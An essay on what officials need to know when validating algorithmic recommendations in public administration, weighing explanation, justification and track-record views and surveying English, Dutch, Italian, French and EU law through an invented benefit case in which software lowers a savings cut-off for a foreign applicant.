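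In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues studied an American algorithm that used patients' expected medical spending to estimate their medical need and allocate healthcare resources. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same expected spending, so the algorithm underestimated their need. Someone could know exactly how it calculated spending and still not know whether it helped the right people. That depends on whether help should go to those who need it most or those who would benefit most, which the formula doesn't determine.

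The case also shows why the formula is useful. People had to know that the algorithm predicted spending before they could ask whether spending was a fair proxy for need. The helpful information was a design choice, which is part of process transparency, rather than the model's weights.

An imagined medical case supports the fourth step better. Software recommends palliative care for a man with late-stage cancer, while his doctor favours chemotherapy. An explanation shows that his ethnicity contributed to the recommendation, and the doctor might reject the recommendation for that reason. But palliative care suits him better, because shared meals are central to his culture and chemotherapy would take away his enjoyment of food. The doctor had recorded his background in her notes but overlooked what it meant for this choice. A justification would have included that connection, whereas an explanation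 that mentioned only his ethnicity might have led her to the wrong treatment.

Defenders of justification imagine a two-part system. A black box makes the recommendation, and a second model, trained on the relevant subject and moral philosophy, writes an argument for it. The argument does not have to describe how the black box worked.

The second model may write something persuasive whether or not the recommendation is right. Supporters accept this risk but argue that people find mistakes more easily in someone else's argument than in their own. They also expect an argument for a wrong answer to contain a false claim or a bad inference that an expert could notice.

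In Marta's case, the official has no such mistake to notice. She does have €900 in savings, which covers a month and a half of costs, and that can count as "enough". If the text had said €9,000, the official could have caught the mistake by opening the bank statement. The text is harmful because its reasoning is sound under one lawful reading of the rule, but it leaves out that the software uses a different reading for citizens.

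Defenders discuss a similar case about bank loans, in which applicants of different races face different credit-score thresholds, each reasonable by itself. They propose regular audits that compare the justifications given in different cases. An auditor with both files would see that the same savings were "enough" for Marta but not for Jan. This would work if the justifications always cited the deciding fact. But if the rule covers many circumstances, the second model could cite Marta's savings in her case and an expected rent increase in Jan's, and the two justifications would not obviously conflict.

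They also argue that an unfair algorithm does not make a decision unfair if the human decides by consistent standards. That holds for an official who already requires three months of savings from everyone, and who would therefore reject the recommendation and pay Marta, whatever had caused the recommendation. But an official with no fixed view of what is "enough" may adopt whichever cut-off the software applies to each applicant, without realising that it uses two.

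### Knowing what one is doing

Other philosophers start from responsibility. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) describe a personnel manager, Herbert, who rejects an applicant, April, on a hiring system's advice. The system marked her down because she is a black woman. Herbert doesn't know this, and the system's accreditation gave him good grounds to trust it.

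Their argument relies on the epistemic condition, which holds that people are directly responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing under the relevant description. Someone who turns on a light and, through a freak fault, electrocutes a neighbour is responsible for flipping the switch but not for the death. Herbert knows that he is rejecting April but cannot know that he is discriminating against her, so he isn't directly responsible for the discrimination, and possibly nobody else is either.

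Marta's official is in Herbert's position, and the attached text makes this worse by making the refusal sound respectable. A faithful explanation that listed nationality would let the official see that following the recommendation could mean treating Marta worse because she is foreign. The official could see this even if the explanation didn't settle whether €900 is enough.

Software may also discriminate through proxies, such as the language of the application form. Baum and colleagues think a proxy will usually look suspicious or irrelevant to the official, and that either impression should prompt the official to check how the system rated similar people. They accept that this depends on background knowledge. An official who had never heard of biased models might think the language of a form was harmless.

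Herbert's problem gets harder in a second version of the story, where he has already placed April among his top three candidates and the system leaves her out. The system may be biased, or it may have excluded her because people with her qualifications soon move to better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so his choice to follow or ignore the advice is arbitrary.

A justification would help Herbert if it happened to include the point about people leaving. But the second model in the imagined two-part system generates an argument for the recommendation that need not reflect what caused it. It could produce a decent argument that April lacks some other skill, and Herbert would never learn of the pattern that actually counted against her. Baum and colleagues favour explaining the system's output here in terms of reasons, which a person can weigh against their own. Whether software can have reasons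 is disputed, but Schmidt, Baum and colleagues argue in *The Reasons of AI Systems* that it can be fitting to talk this way. They start from the observation that people use these systems because they work so well.

*Critical Engagement* makes a related argument about doctors, who could use transparency to assess a model's reasons as they would a colleague's and revise their own judgement if the reasons were good. The comparison also suits casework, where an official who doubts a colleague's draft can ask, "Would you have written this about a citizen?" The second model's text doesn't give the official the information needed to answer that question.

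The cancer example is still a fair warning to this side. Suppose Marta had €3,000, enough for five months. She would be over the cut-off for citizens too, so refusing her would be consistent with how the authority treats Jan. An official who saw "nationality" on the list and rejected the recommendation only because of it would pay someone the authority would refuse even if she were a citizen. The explanation gives the official grounds to reopen the question, but the official then has to answer it from the applicant's finances.

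### Can a good track record replace both?

On the reliability view, an official may rely on a system that has performed well in proper tests, even if nobody can explain its outputs. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) describes this view and then criticises it. Durán and Jongsma, two of its main defenders, hold that a medical system can deserve trust because a reliable process produced its results. London adds that medicine has long used treatments without understanding why they work, and that patients suffer if doctors choose a less accurate system because it is easier to explain.

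To meet Durán's standard, a system must score well in technical tests, be properly specified and maintained, and use inputs that experts regard as reliable indicators. A system that predicted criminality from photographs of faces would fail even if it scored well, because experts do not think faces reveal criminality. The hardship software should fail for the same reason, since nationality has no bearing on how long €900 lasts. But experts could apply this requirement only if someone had found out that the software was using nationality, so the reliability view needs some transparency.

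Loi and colleagues propose "design publicity", which means publishing what a system is for, how its designers turned that goal into specifications, and how well it achieves the goal. Marta's official would learn that the software was supposed to judge savings against costs and, for example, that reviewers had agreed with 95 per cent of its recommendations. But a reviewer who looked at Marta's refusal and Jan's payment separately could have agreed with both, so Marta's case could be among the 95 per cent.

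A breakdown by nationality would reveal more. Buijsman reports Krishnan's argument that people can detect and correct bias from the distribution of outcomes, without explaining the model. The authority could expose the discrimination this way by comparing applicants whose savings covered between one and three months. It would find that the software recommended refusal for the foreign nationals and payment for the citizens. But the authority would need to hold data on nationality and choose a comparison that isolates the right applicants, and an official with only one file can do neither.

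Overall accuracy is also a poor guide when the official disagrees with the software. Suppose each case has one right answer out of two, and the software and the official make mistakes independently. If the software is right with probability s and the official with probability o, the chance that the software is right when they disagree is:

$$P(\text{software right} \mid \text{disagreement}) = \frac{s(1-o)}{s(1-o) + (1-s)\,o}$$

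With s = 0.95 and o = 0.90, this gives 0.095 / 0.140, or about 68 per cent. If the official has checked the documents carefully enough to be right 99 times in 100, it falls to about 16 per cent. The software's record is the same in both calculations. The official needs to find out whether they have missed something, which they cannot learn from the record but can learn from a specific reason. This is why defenders of justification also reject the reliability view. They point out that a parole board needs more than a psychiatrist's excellent record at predicting reoffending, because the prisoner will want to know how it could be true that he is still dangerous.

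Baum and colleagues concede that an official can sometimes rely on a track record to settle a disagreement. They add that the record may be hard to establish in cases such as hiring, where nobody can easily tell whether a company chose the best applicant. The same applies to hardship grants, where the only measure of a right decision may be what another official thought.

Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, object to the reliability view on different grounds. They consider a doctor who relies on an opaque system to predict whether a patient's breast cancer will return. They argue that even if the prediction is right and the system is generally reliable, the doctor does not know that the prediction is right. Because the system might have malfunctioned, the doctor cannot check its output, and the stakes are high, the doctor is in their view right by luck,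 which is incompatible with knowledge.

This objection is strongest for forecasts, such as OxRec's estimate that someone will reoffend, which a probation officer cannot look up anywhere. It is weaker for a recommendation about Marta's savings. The official can open her bank statement, divide €900 by €600, and find that the money will last a month and a half, without relying on the software. But this calculation doesn't explain why a month and a half should be enough for her.

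### The lawyers' standard

In *What's in the Box?*, Olsen, Slosser and colleagues (2019) argue from administrative law for a position close to the justification view. They distinguish a legal explanation, which shows how the law and the facts lead to a decision, from a causal one, which describes the mechanism that produced it. A legal explanation consists of the legislation the decision rests on, the important facts, and the main connections between them, including any use of discretion.

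Olsen and colleagues give the example of a Danish parent who claims compensation for earnings lost while caring for a sick child. If the authority refuses because the illness is not "serious", the parent needs to know what the statute means by "serious" and why this illness falls short. Nobody would expect an account of the caseworker's brain activity, and Olsen and colleagues see no more reason to demand an account of an algorithm's mathematics. They generally support work on more transparent algorithms but oppose making such transparency a condition for using software in public administration.

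An official who checks algorithmic recommendations has been compared with a translator who uses Google Translate for a first draft. The algorithm is secret, but readers care only whether the finished translation is good. The comparison is useful for decisions with one right answer. Like the translator, the official can correct the draft against the original.

It works less well for Marta. A sentence often has several good translations, and choosing one over another rarely hurts anyone. The hardship rule also has two defensible readings, but the choice between them decides whether she can pay her rent. If software consistently picks the harsher reading for foreigners, the drafts can be discriminatory as a set even if each one is good on its own.

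Olsen and colleagues recognize that a model can pick up legally invalid features, such as a citizen's gender, because they predict the outcome, but they set bad data aside as a separate issue. They also argue that officials rubber-stamping machine drafts is a problem only if the drafts are legally worse than human work. A reviewer who judged Marta's draft by itself would probably find it no worse.

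### The administrative Turing test

Olsen and colleagues propose an "administrative Turing test" to keep machine drafts up to the human standard. It is named after Alan Turing's 1950 test of whether a judge could tell a computer's written answers from a person's. An authority could use algorithmic decisions only if a caseworker could not immediately tell them apart from human ones.

In one version, a human and an algorithm each draft a decision on the same case. A senior official finalises the more convincing draft without knowing which one the algorithm wrote. The final decision then becomes part of the algorithm's training data. In another version, the authority randomly divides its cases between human and machine drafters and sends all the drafts to the senior official. The human drafts give the algorithm new examples, so that it can adapt to changes such as a newly recognised illness.

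For Marta, two drafts would be much better than one. If the human drafter thought that a month and a half was too little, the senior official would have a refusal and a payment side by side and would see that the rule is open to interpretation. But neither draft would mention nationality, and the senior official might still choose the refusal because it was better written. The algorithm would learn from that choice to refuse people like Marta. If the human drafter shared the bias in the past decisions, both drafts would recommend refusal and the senior official would see no conflict.

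Dividing the cases at random would let the authority compare the machine's drafts with the human ones, because the two sets of applicants should be alike on average. If the machine drafted refusals for foreign nationals more often than the human drafters did, the authority would have reason to investigate. The comparison would not give the official a second opinion on Marta.

The test is a proposal, and the version with two drafts would use up much of the time that authorities hope to save by automating. The pass mark is also odd for this purpose, because a draft passes if nobody can distinguish it from a human's. Passing shows only that the draft reads like legal work, and Marta's refusal already reads that way.

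### Challenging the cut-off

Henin and Le Métayer (2021) propose a way to contest the rule itself. As Buijsman describes their framework, someone who disagrees with a decision can suggest a different decision boundary, the line that separates one outcome from another. The framework tests this boundary against the system's, with the aim of showing that a different decision would be better overall. Marta, or an official acting on her behalf, could suggest that savings should count as enough only when they cover three months.

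This could expose the problem quickly, because the test would compare the one-month boundary used for her with the three-month boundary the software already uses for citizens. Buijsman doubts that it would work with opaque systems, since nobody may know where their boundaries lie. In Marta's case, someone could partly get round this by running her file again with only the nationality changed and seeing whether the system then recommended payment. This check does not require seeing the model's inner workings, but it would miss discrimination through proxies such as the language of the form.

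Whether a one-month or three-month savings cut-off is better overall is partly a political question, because the two reflect different views of how much hardship people should bear before the state helps them. Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that the public needs justifications of whole systems that appeal to politically determined standards, and a savings cut-off is a natural subject for such a justification.

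### Letting the official decide without a recommendation

Buijsman agrees with critics of opaque software that accuracy alone is not enough, partly because people often rely on such software too much or too little. But current explanation methods have mostly failed to help people understand a system well enough to predict its behaviour. Buijsman therefore suggests giving software a different role, so that officials can explain the final decision without mentioning the software.

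For example, a health insurer's software might score claims and automatically pay those above a threshold. An employee assesses the rest without advice from the software, and each rejected claimant can then ask a person for the reasons. Similarly, when a patient may have sepsis, software can propose hypotheses and further tests without giving a verdict, so doctors can base the diagnosis on test results they understand.

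If the hardship authority copied the insurer, Marta's official would receive her file with no recommendation and no persuasive text. The official could then not be misled by a bad argument, but nationality would still affect the outcome. The software would pay Jan automatically because he is below the cut-off for citizens, and send Marta's file to an official who might decide in good faith that a month and a half is enough. The official could fully explain the refusal, and Marta would still be worse off than a citizen in the same position. The Home Office's sorting of visa applications had a similar weakness.

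The sepsis design may suit casework better. Software that requested next month's rent bill or a missing payslip would add evidence to the file without proposing an outcome. An authority would still need to check whether the software requested more documents from foreign nationals than from citizens.

### When the cause of a recommendation matters

The hardship case can go wrong in two quite different ways, and what the official receives determines which of them is visible:

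| What the official receives | The savings belong to someone else | Nationality lowered the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| A justification, with the documents it cites | Visible on the bank statement | Hidden, because the reason given is lawful |
| A faithful output explanation | Hidden, unless it leads the official to the bank statement | Visible, or suggested by a proxy |
| The system's overall accuracy | Hidden | Hidden |
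| Outcomes by nationality for similar applicants | Hidden | Visible as a pattern, though not proved for Marta |
| A second draft by a human | Visible if the other drafter checked the name | Suggested if the drafts disagree |

If a rule has only one right answer, there is a convincing case that the official needs only a justification for that answer. An official who can confirm someone's income and compare it with a legal limit does not need to know how the software reached the same result. Even if the software used the person's nationality, the decision in this case is right, and the fault is for the people who maintain the software to fix.

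How the system reached its answer matters when the rule allows more than one, as it does in many sensitive cases. A good argument for refusing Marta shows that an official may refuse her, but not why she should be refused when Jan is paid. In her case, the reason is her nationality.

The cause also matters if the law forbids a ground, as the Dutch data protection authority found it did for the use of nationality in the childcare benefit model. Whether the answer is right then depends partly on the grounds for it. Defenders of justification can reply that only the software used the prohibited ground, and that the official based the decision on the savings. That reply succeeds only if the official would have refused Marta without the recommendation. If the recommendation changed the decision, nationality decided the case without the official knowing.

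The official who validates a recommendation needs a justification in every sensitive case, with documents to support its facts. Where a case involves discretion or a prohibited ground, someone must also find out what drives the recommendations. A specialist can do this without examining the model's inner workings, by changing the nationality in test files and comparing outcomes for similar applicants, and then tell officials what the tests found. Defenders of justification accept openness about training data and testing, which is part of process transparency. Much of their objection is to the narrower demand to see a model's inner workings.

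The authority could also rely less on those tests by writing a three-month cut-off into its guidance. The official could then see from the bank statement that Marta should be paid.

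## What does the law require the official to know?

Few laws would have required anyone to tell Marta's official about the two cut-offs. Most rules on algorithmic decisions give rights to the person affected or place duties on the authority as a whole, and do not specify what the official who signs the decision must be able to see. Some of these rules do not apply when a human takes a real part in the decision, so they cover a recommendation only if the official fails to check it properly.

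### The English duty to inquire

English administrative law expects decision-makers to inform themselves before they decide. The leading case arose in 1976, when a newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, dropped its predecessor's plan to replace selective grammar schools with comprehensive ones. It then had little time to select pupils for the coming year, and teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary thought the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out the old plan. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against him.

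Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had put the right question to himself and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it (Huq 2026, *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*). The minister knew about the threat from the teachers but had not found out whether the council could manage without them.

Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, this duty should cover the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. How much an authority has to find out would depend on the statute and on how heavily it relies on the system. Marta's authority would have to find out a lot, because its officials receive a ready-made refusal and may simply adopt it.

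However, the courts give authorities wide discretion over how much to find out. In a 2014 case about the reburial of Richard III, the High Court held that it is mainly for the authority to decide what inquiries to make and how far to take them. A court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough, and the missing information must be so central that deciding without it was irrational. It does not intervene merely because further inquiries would have been sensible. An authority that had measured its software's overall accuracy but never compared results by nationality might well pass this test.

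Paul Craig, who wrote a standard textbook on English administrative law, thinks the duty should be more demanding where AI contributes significantly to a decision. He doubts that the existing test is strict enough, and suggests stricter review where AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq replies that the existing test is adequate, because information about a system becomes central once an authority relies on it heavily. The two approaches would often lead to the same result, but they could differ in Marta's case. A court applying stricter review could ask why nobody had compared foreign nationals with citizens, even if most authorities wouldn't have thought to do so.

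The existing test gets tougher as discretion widens. In the 2019 Balajigari case, the Court of Appeal repeated that an authority with wide discretion has a greater need for all the relevant information. The Home Office had refused to let some migrants settle because the earnings they had declared to it did not match their tax records. The court held that officials could not treat a discrepancy as dishonesty without first giving the applicants a chance to explain. An official who receives a fraud flag based on an income mismatch is in much the same position and needs the claimant's explanation as well as the two figures.

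### A human check is not always a defence

In the Bridges judgment of 2020, the English Court of Appeal considered a system in which a human checked the software's results. South Wales Police used facial recognition to compare passers-by with a watchlist, and an officer looked at each match before anyone acted on it. The court found that the force had breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their work affects groups such as women and ethnic minorities. The force had never satisfied itself that the software was free of unacceptable racial or sexual bias. It pointed to the officer's check, but the court did not think this was enough, partly because humans also make mistakes in identifying people.

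The equality duty therefore covers some of what the duty to inquire does not. It applies to recommendations and requires a comparison between groups. But the duty falls on the authority, and the judgment does not require that the officer looking at the match receive the results.

A joint legal opinion published as Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026) considers both the authority and the official. It concerns two Home Office tools based on language models, one that summarises asylum interviews and one that searches information about applicants' countries of origin. Courts examine asylum decisions especially closely because a mistake can expose someone to torture. Counsel therefore think that the Home Office has a heightened duty to inquire, and would risk breaching it unless it did the following:

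- measured how often the tools produce inaccurate text;
- assessed whether they make asylum decisions worse;
- tested them for bias and discrimination;
- compared them with other ways of saving time;
- kept monitoring all this after the launch.

The official has a separate duty to consider everything relevant to the claim, including the applicant's own testimony. In counsel's view, the software cannot fulfil this duty for the official. Officials may use the summaries as an aid if they still examine all the source material. An official who reads only the summary may miss a relevant fact that it omits, and the decision could then be unlawful even if everything in the summary was true. Counsel also object that the summaries do not cite the source material, which makes them hard to check.

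The opinion was written for a campaign group and relies on public information about the tools, so a court with the Home Office's evidence might reach a different conclusion. Its point about source material is more likely to be accepted, because it rests on an ordinary rule that also applies to summaries written by people.

### What an English judge would ask the official

Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, has suggested what courts should look for when an official has used an automated system. In a lecture to government lawyers, Sales (2025), in *AI and Public Law*, proposed that they examine whether the official considered four matters in particular:

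- whether the inputs are relevant to the decision and have a justifiable link to its purpose;
- how accurately the system performs in live use;
- how important the factors outside the algorithm are to the decision;
- how uncertain the causal link is between the inputs and the prediction.

Marta's official could not have considered the first item on the list without knowing that nationality was an input. The list would therefore require something close to process transparency, at least about the system's design and performance. It does not include where each figure in the file came from, but an official who relies on another person's bank statement would breach the older rule against deciding on incorrect facts.

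Sales also warns that an official who uses an output for a decision it was not meant to support may be taking an irrelevant consideration into account. The Dutch benefits office did this when it took scores meant for sorting applications and used them in other investigations. To avoid this mistake, an official has to know what the output is for.

The lecture does not bind any court, and its four matters seem to apply more to officials who use an output as a reason than to those who receive a file without knowing that software picked it. DWP's officials do not see the risk rating on an advance, so they can hardly be expected to weigh its inputs.

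In a 2005 case about a ban on the herbal remedy kava-kava, the Court of Appeal refused to assume that the minister who made the decision knew everything his civil servants knew. He could rely on a briefing, but it had to include whatever the law obliged him to consider. If courts took the same view of caseworkers, an authority could not defend a decision by pointing to a test report that its data scientists had never passed on. The caseworker would not have to read the report, but would need to be told the part that was relevant to the case.

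Sales suggests that when claimants cannot find out how a system works and there are signs of a systemic problem, courts could require the authority to explain the system's operation and results beyond the single case. This would put pressure on authorities to keep an explanation ready for a judge, which they could also give to the official. He advises courts to look carefully at reasons produced after the event, especially if the responsible official can't explain why the system reached its result.

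### Choices, data and assumptions

Courts and legislators elsewhere in Europe have been more specific about what an authority must disclose. AERIUS is Dutch government software that calculates how much nitrogen a project such as a livestock farm would deposit on protected nature areas. Officials used the results to decide on permits, and environmental groups challenged some of the permits in court. In May 2017 the Council of State, the highest general administrative court in the Netherlands, noted that such software can be a black box to the people affected.

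The court held that the responsible ministers had to publish the choices they had made and the data and assumptions they had used, fully, in good time and without waiting for a request, so that others could assess them and dispute them with reasons. In 2018 the Dutch Supreme Court adopted a similar rule for property valuations used in taxation. Both judgments apply even to decisions that are only partly automated, so they cover an official who relies on a calculation.

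The phrase "choices, data and assumptions" covers much of what Cobbe and colleagues want authorities to record. Under a rule that required disclosing these, the Robodebt department would have had to disclose its assumption that people earn the same amount every fortnight. The Dutch courts wanted to give citizens a fair chance against the government, and did not say what officials should know. Officials can read what the authority publishes, but it describes the software in general. An official who doubts one farm's nitrogen figure still has to find out how many animals someone entered for that farm.

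Italy's Council of State went further in April 2019, in judgment 2270. Software had assigned teachers to posts, some in provinces far from where they lived. The court accepted that automation could make administration more efficient but required the algorithm to be "knowable". This requirement covered who created the algorithm, how they developed it, how it made decisions, its priorities and the data it treated as relevant. The technical formula also had to come with an explanation of the legal rule it represented.

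Iorio (2026), in *Transparency Warranties for Algorithmic Decisions in Administrative Procedures*, places this in an Italian tradition. In 1908, Filippo Turati, a member of parliament, said that the administration should be a glass house. As Iorio describes the modern principle, the authority must not only publish how it decided but also make its reasoning understandable to the person affected. This standard is useful for officials too, because a published formula helps them decide whether the law allows the result only if they can connect the formula to the statute.

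A second judgment, number 8472 of December 2019, added that an algorithm should not be the only basis for a decision. A human must be able to check, validate or refute the result, which is almost exactly the official's task. Building on this, an Italian law of 2025 on AI limits the technology to a supporting role in administrative decisions and makes a person solely responsible for them.

The teacher software followed rules that people had written, so someone could in principle have translated them into legal language, but nobody can do this for a neural network with thousands of learned weights. The Italian principle may therefore rule out such a model for some decisions, or an authority may argue that knowing the model's purpose, data and tested behaviour is enough. The judgments in the teacher cases do not settle which view is correct for complex models.

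### France's list of disclosures

France has put the requirements into its code on relations between the public and the administration. When an authority makes an individual decision on the basis of an algorithm, it must say so in the decision. If the person asks, it must also explain in an intelligible form:

- how, and how much, the algorithm contributed to the decision;
- which data it processed and where they came from;
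- its parameters and, where relevant, their weights, as applied to this person;
- which operations it carried out.

The list covers recommendations as well as automated decisions, because the requirement to describe how much the algorithm contributed only makes sense if an official may have contributed the rest. The list is also unusually close to process transparency, because it includes the sources of the data as well as the weights. In the invented fraud case, those sources could have made it possible to trace the income mismatch to the payslip. Marta could also have learned from the weights that her nationality had lowered the cut-off, if the authority could say what its software had learned.

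These rights belong to the person affected, who receives the explanation only on request and after the decision. An authority that can produce the explanation for Marta could show it to the official handling her case beforehand, but the code does not require this. The duty also has an exception for information whose disclosure would harm certain protected interests, including the prevention and detection of offences. Fraud models may therefore be exempt, even though their results can be among the most damaging for claimants.

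In June 2018, while reviewing a law that allowed more decisions based on an algorithm alone, the French Constitutional Council added a stricter condition for such decisions. The authority must have enough control over the algorithm and its changes to explain to the person affected, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it was applied. An authority therefore cannot base a decision solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

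This condition allows a machine learning model that learns from past data and then stays fixed until someone approves an update, because such a model does not revise its own rules in the sense the Council meant. The condition does not directly apply if an official makes the final decision. Marta's authority could comply by approving each version of its software, but it would have to understand each version before it could explain the result to her.

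### When a recommendation already counts as the decision

Data protection law distinguishes more sharply between automated and human decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions apply, for example, where a law authorises the decision and protects the person's interests. If any human signature were enough to take a decision outside Article 22, organisations could easily avoid it.

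The EU Court of Justice closed part of this gap in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave lenders scores predicting whether people would repay, and a lender had refused someone a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only provided the score and the lender made the decision. According to an Eerste Kamer document, the court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the outcome depends mainly on it, even when a human takes the final decision.

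For an authority, whether officials' judgement affects the result matters more than how many officials look at a case. The authority could measure how often officials depart from the software's recommendations. A low rate would not prove rubber-stamping, since the software might usually be right, but it would be a reason to check what officials do with the files.

If Article 22 applies, the affected person can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025, the court explained what this means in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. It might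 be enough to tell her how much different personal data would have changed the result.

The word "actually" rules out a justification from a second model that argues plausibly for refusing Marta without regard to what caused the recommendation. The court did accept something like a counterfactual, which can be faithful and still not reveal that an input is false. The woman could at least see her own data and object if it was wrong, whereas an official may see the data without knowing enough about the person to notice the error.

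If officials assess the case themselves, neither Article 22 nor this right to an explanation of the logic applies. The person affected can still see and correct their personal data, but may learn less about the recommendation than if the official had approved it without checking. That is defensible if the official's reasons fully explain the decision, but less so in Marta's case, where the software has influenced an official who is unaware of the cut-off.

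The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Article 22B restricts solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. Article 22D lets ministers make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

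Since 5 February 2026, the safeguards in Article 22C have given people the rights to receive information about a significant automated decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Huq points out that these safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced them. The Act does not list what the official has to see for their involvement to be meaningful. The duty to inquire, which applies to any official with a legal power to decide, therefore still matters in Britain.

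### What passenger checks require

One judgment does describe what a human reviewer needs, the EU Court of Justice's June 2022 ruling in Ligue des droits humains. Belgium's League of Human Rights had challenged a system, set up under an EU directive, in which member states compare airline passengers' booking records with databases and risk criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. A human must individually review every match before the authorities act on it.

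The court had figures showing that at least five out of six people identified by the automated process in 2018 and 2019 were found, after review, to be false matches. The court held that member states must give reviewers clear and precise rules, with objective criteria for checking whether a match really concerns someone who may be involved in these offences and whether the automated process is free of discrimination. The authorities must also keep records so that others can check whether the process is lawful, and must prefer the reviewer's result if it differs from the machine's.

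The directive requires the authorities to set the risk criteria in advance, so the court concluded that they could not use self-learning systems that change the criteria or their weights without human intervention and review. It added that the opacity of AI could make it impossible to understand why a program had produced a match. That could make the individual review pointless and leave the passenger without an effective remedy.

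This judgment comes closer than any of the other judgments to requiring that an official know how the system reached its answer. The reviewer has to check both the match and whether the process discriminates, and the passenger's booking record alone would not show discrimination. The reasoning would apply well to Marta's official, but its legal force is narrower because it interprets a particular directive, which permits the surveillance of millions of people who are not suspected of anything. A benefits authority could argue that its claimants chose to apply and that its officials have a full file, whereas passenger reviewers often start with little more than a booking.

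### What makes human involvement meaningful

Regulators have had to specify what the legislation left open. European data protection guidelines say that human oversight must be more than a token gesture and that the reviewer should consider all the relevant data. Sales uses much the same test for English administrative law, and adds that the official must have the authority and competence to change the decision. However much they knew, the assessors using Australia's aged-care tool would have failed Sales's test because they could not override it.

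The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) develops the idea further in its March 2025 consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention*. The draft suggests asking whether assessors have more information than the algorithm, whether they can get it if not, and whether they can disregard, complete or correct the algorithm's data. It gives the example of an algorithm that treats an exceptionally high amount as a sign of fraud, when a human would quickly recognise that someone had misplaced a comma. Software might likewise flag an empty address field as suspicious when the person's address is protected for their safety.

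According to the draft, more information is not always better. Assessors can bring their own prejudices, and asking someone for further documents can burden them. Data protection law also limits how much an authority may collect, so an official who wants to see everything about a claimant "just in case" would have a legal problem. The authority did not intend the draft as a checklist, because the right questions depend on the decision.

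The government announced the final version in Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) at the end of July. A week later the regulator applied it to the tax authority. In Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), which cites the final guidance, human intervention is meaningful if a person's assessment determines the consequences instead of the computer's. This has three practical implications for the official:

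- They need access to all the data relevant to the decision, including anything the person concerned can add, and must be able to take individual circumstances into account.
- They need enough information and training to understand, at least in outline, how the tool selects a case and how their own assessment shapes the decision.
- They must be able and willing to go against the algorithm, and must not accept the reason it gives for a selection too readily. Time pressure or an unclear system can undermine this.

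If these conditions are not met, the decision may legally count as solely automated. The rule is about recommendations because it determines whether an official has turned one into a human decision. An outline of how the tool works is much less than access to its code, but more than DWP or the Canadian immigration department gives its officials.

This seems to put the Dutch guidance at odds with hiding a model to protect officials' judgement, but the two can be partly combined. An authority could teach all its officials what the model selects for, how often it is wrong and which groups it over-selects, without marking the files it picked. DWP already mixes in random cases, so its officials would still not know why they had received a particular file, but they would know enough to be wary of the patterns the model tends to produce.

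### Selection tools that nobody had documented

The Dutch regulator accepts that many tools only select cases. In earlier advice, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) considered automated risk selection lawful without a specific statute if the authority had examined and addressed the risk of discrimination beforehand, reassessed it periodically, and used the selection to direct meaningful human assessment. The selection must also have no other significant effects by itself. A routine check or a little extra effort is normally acceptable, but recording that someone is a risk, or sharing that record with other agencies, may not be.

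Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection regulator, wants the reason for each selection criterion to be recorded separately, and does not accept experience alone as a justification. The tax authority's answers to the regulator's questions show that its practice fell far short of this. It had more than 100 selection tools in use, the oldest dating from the mid-1990s. For 40 per cent of them, the criteria came from general experience, and for almost 15 per cent, nobody had recorded where the criteria came from. Fewer than 10 per cent had criteria based on statistical analysis.

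The tax authority, the Belastingdienst, reported that humans intervened with more than three-quarters of the tools, but the regulator told it to find out whether that intervention was meaningful. In its response, the tax authority listed this among three serious concerns. Inspectors could hardly have received even an outline of why a tool selected a tax return if nobody had written down the reason for the criterion. This information comes from the tax authority's own answers, which varied in detail between departments, and the regulator may not have seen every document.

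The regulator's view of particular criteria also shows what a useful reason looks like. A rule that compares a tax return with data from an employer or bank can normally be justified, and an inspector can check the two figures. "Assignment to a specialised team" is not a sufficient reason by itself and has the same weakness as the "referred to fraud team" label.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act addresses the people who oversee a system more directly than the GDPR does. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, including many that authorities use to assess eligibility for public benefits, examine asylum and visa applications, or support law enforcement. Article 13 requires providers, usually the developers, to make these systems transparent enough for the authority to interpret and use their output properly. The providers' instructions must cover the system's intended purpose, accuracy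 and known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups and the specifications for input data.

Under Article 14, the system must allow overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its capacities and limitations, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and to stop the system. Article 26 requires the authority to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The authority must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative.

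All this would tell an official a lot about the tool, perhaps including that it performs worse for foreign nationals, which would give Marta's official a reason to check the case more closely. But these articles do not require the authority to link each figure in a case to its source, or to show that the law allows a refusal based on the score. The requirement that input data be "relevant and sufficiently representative" applies to the data in general, so data that meets it can easily include a misfiled payslip.

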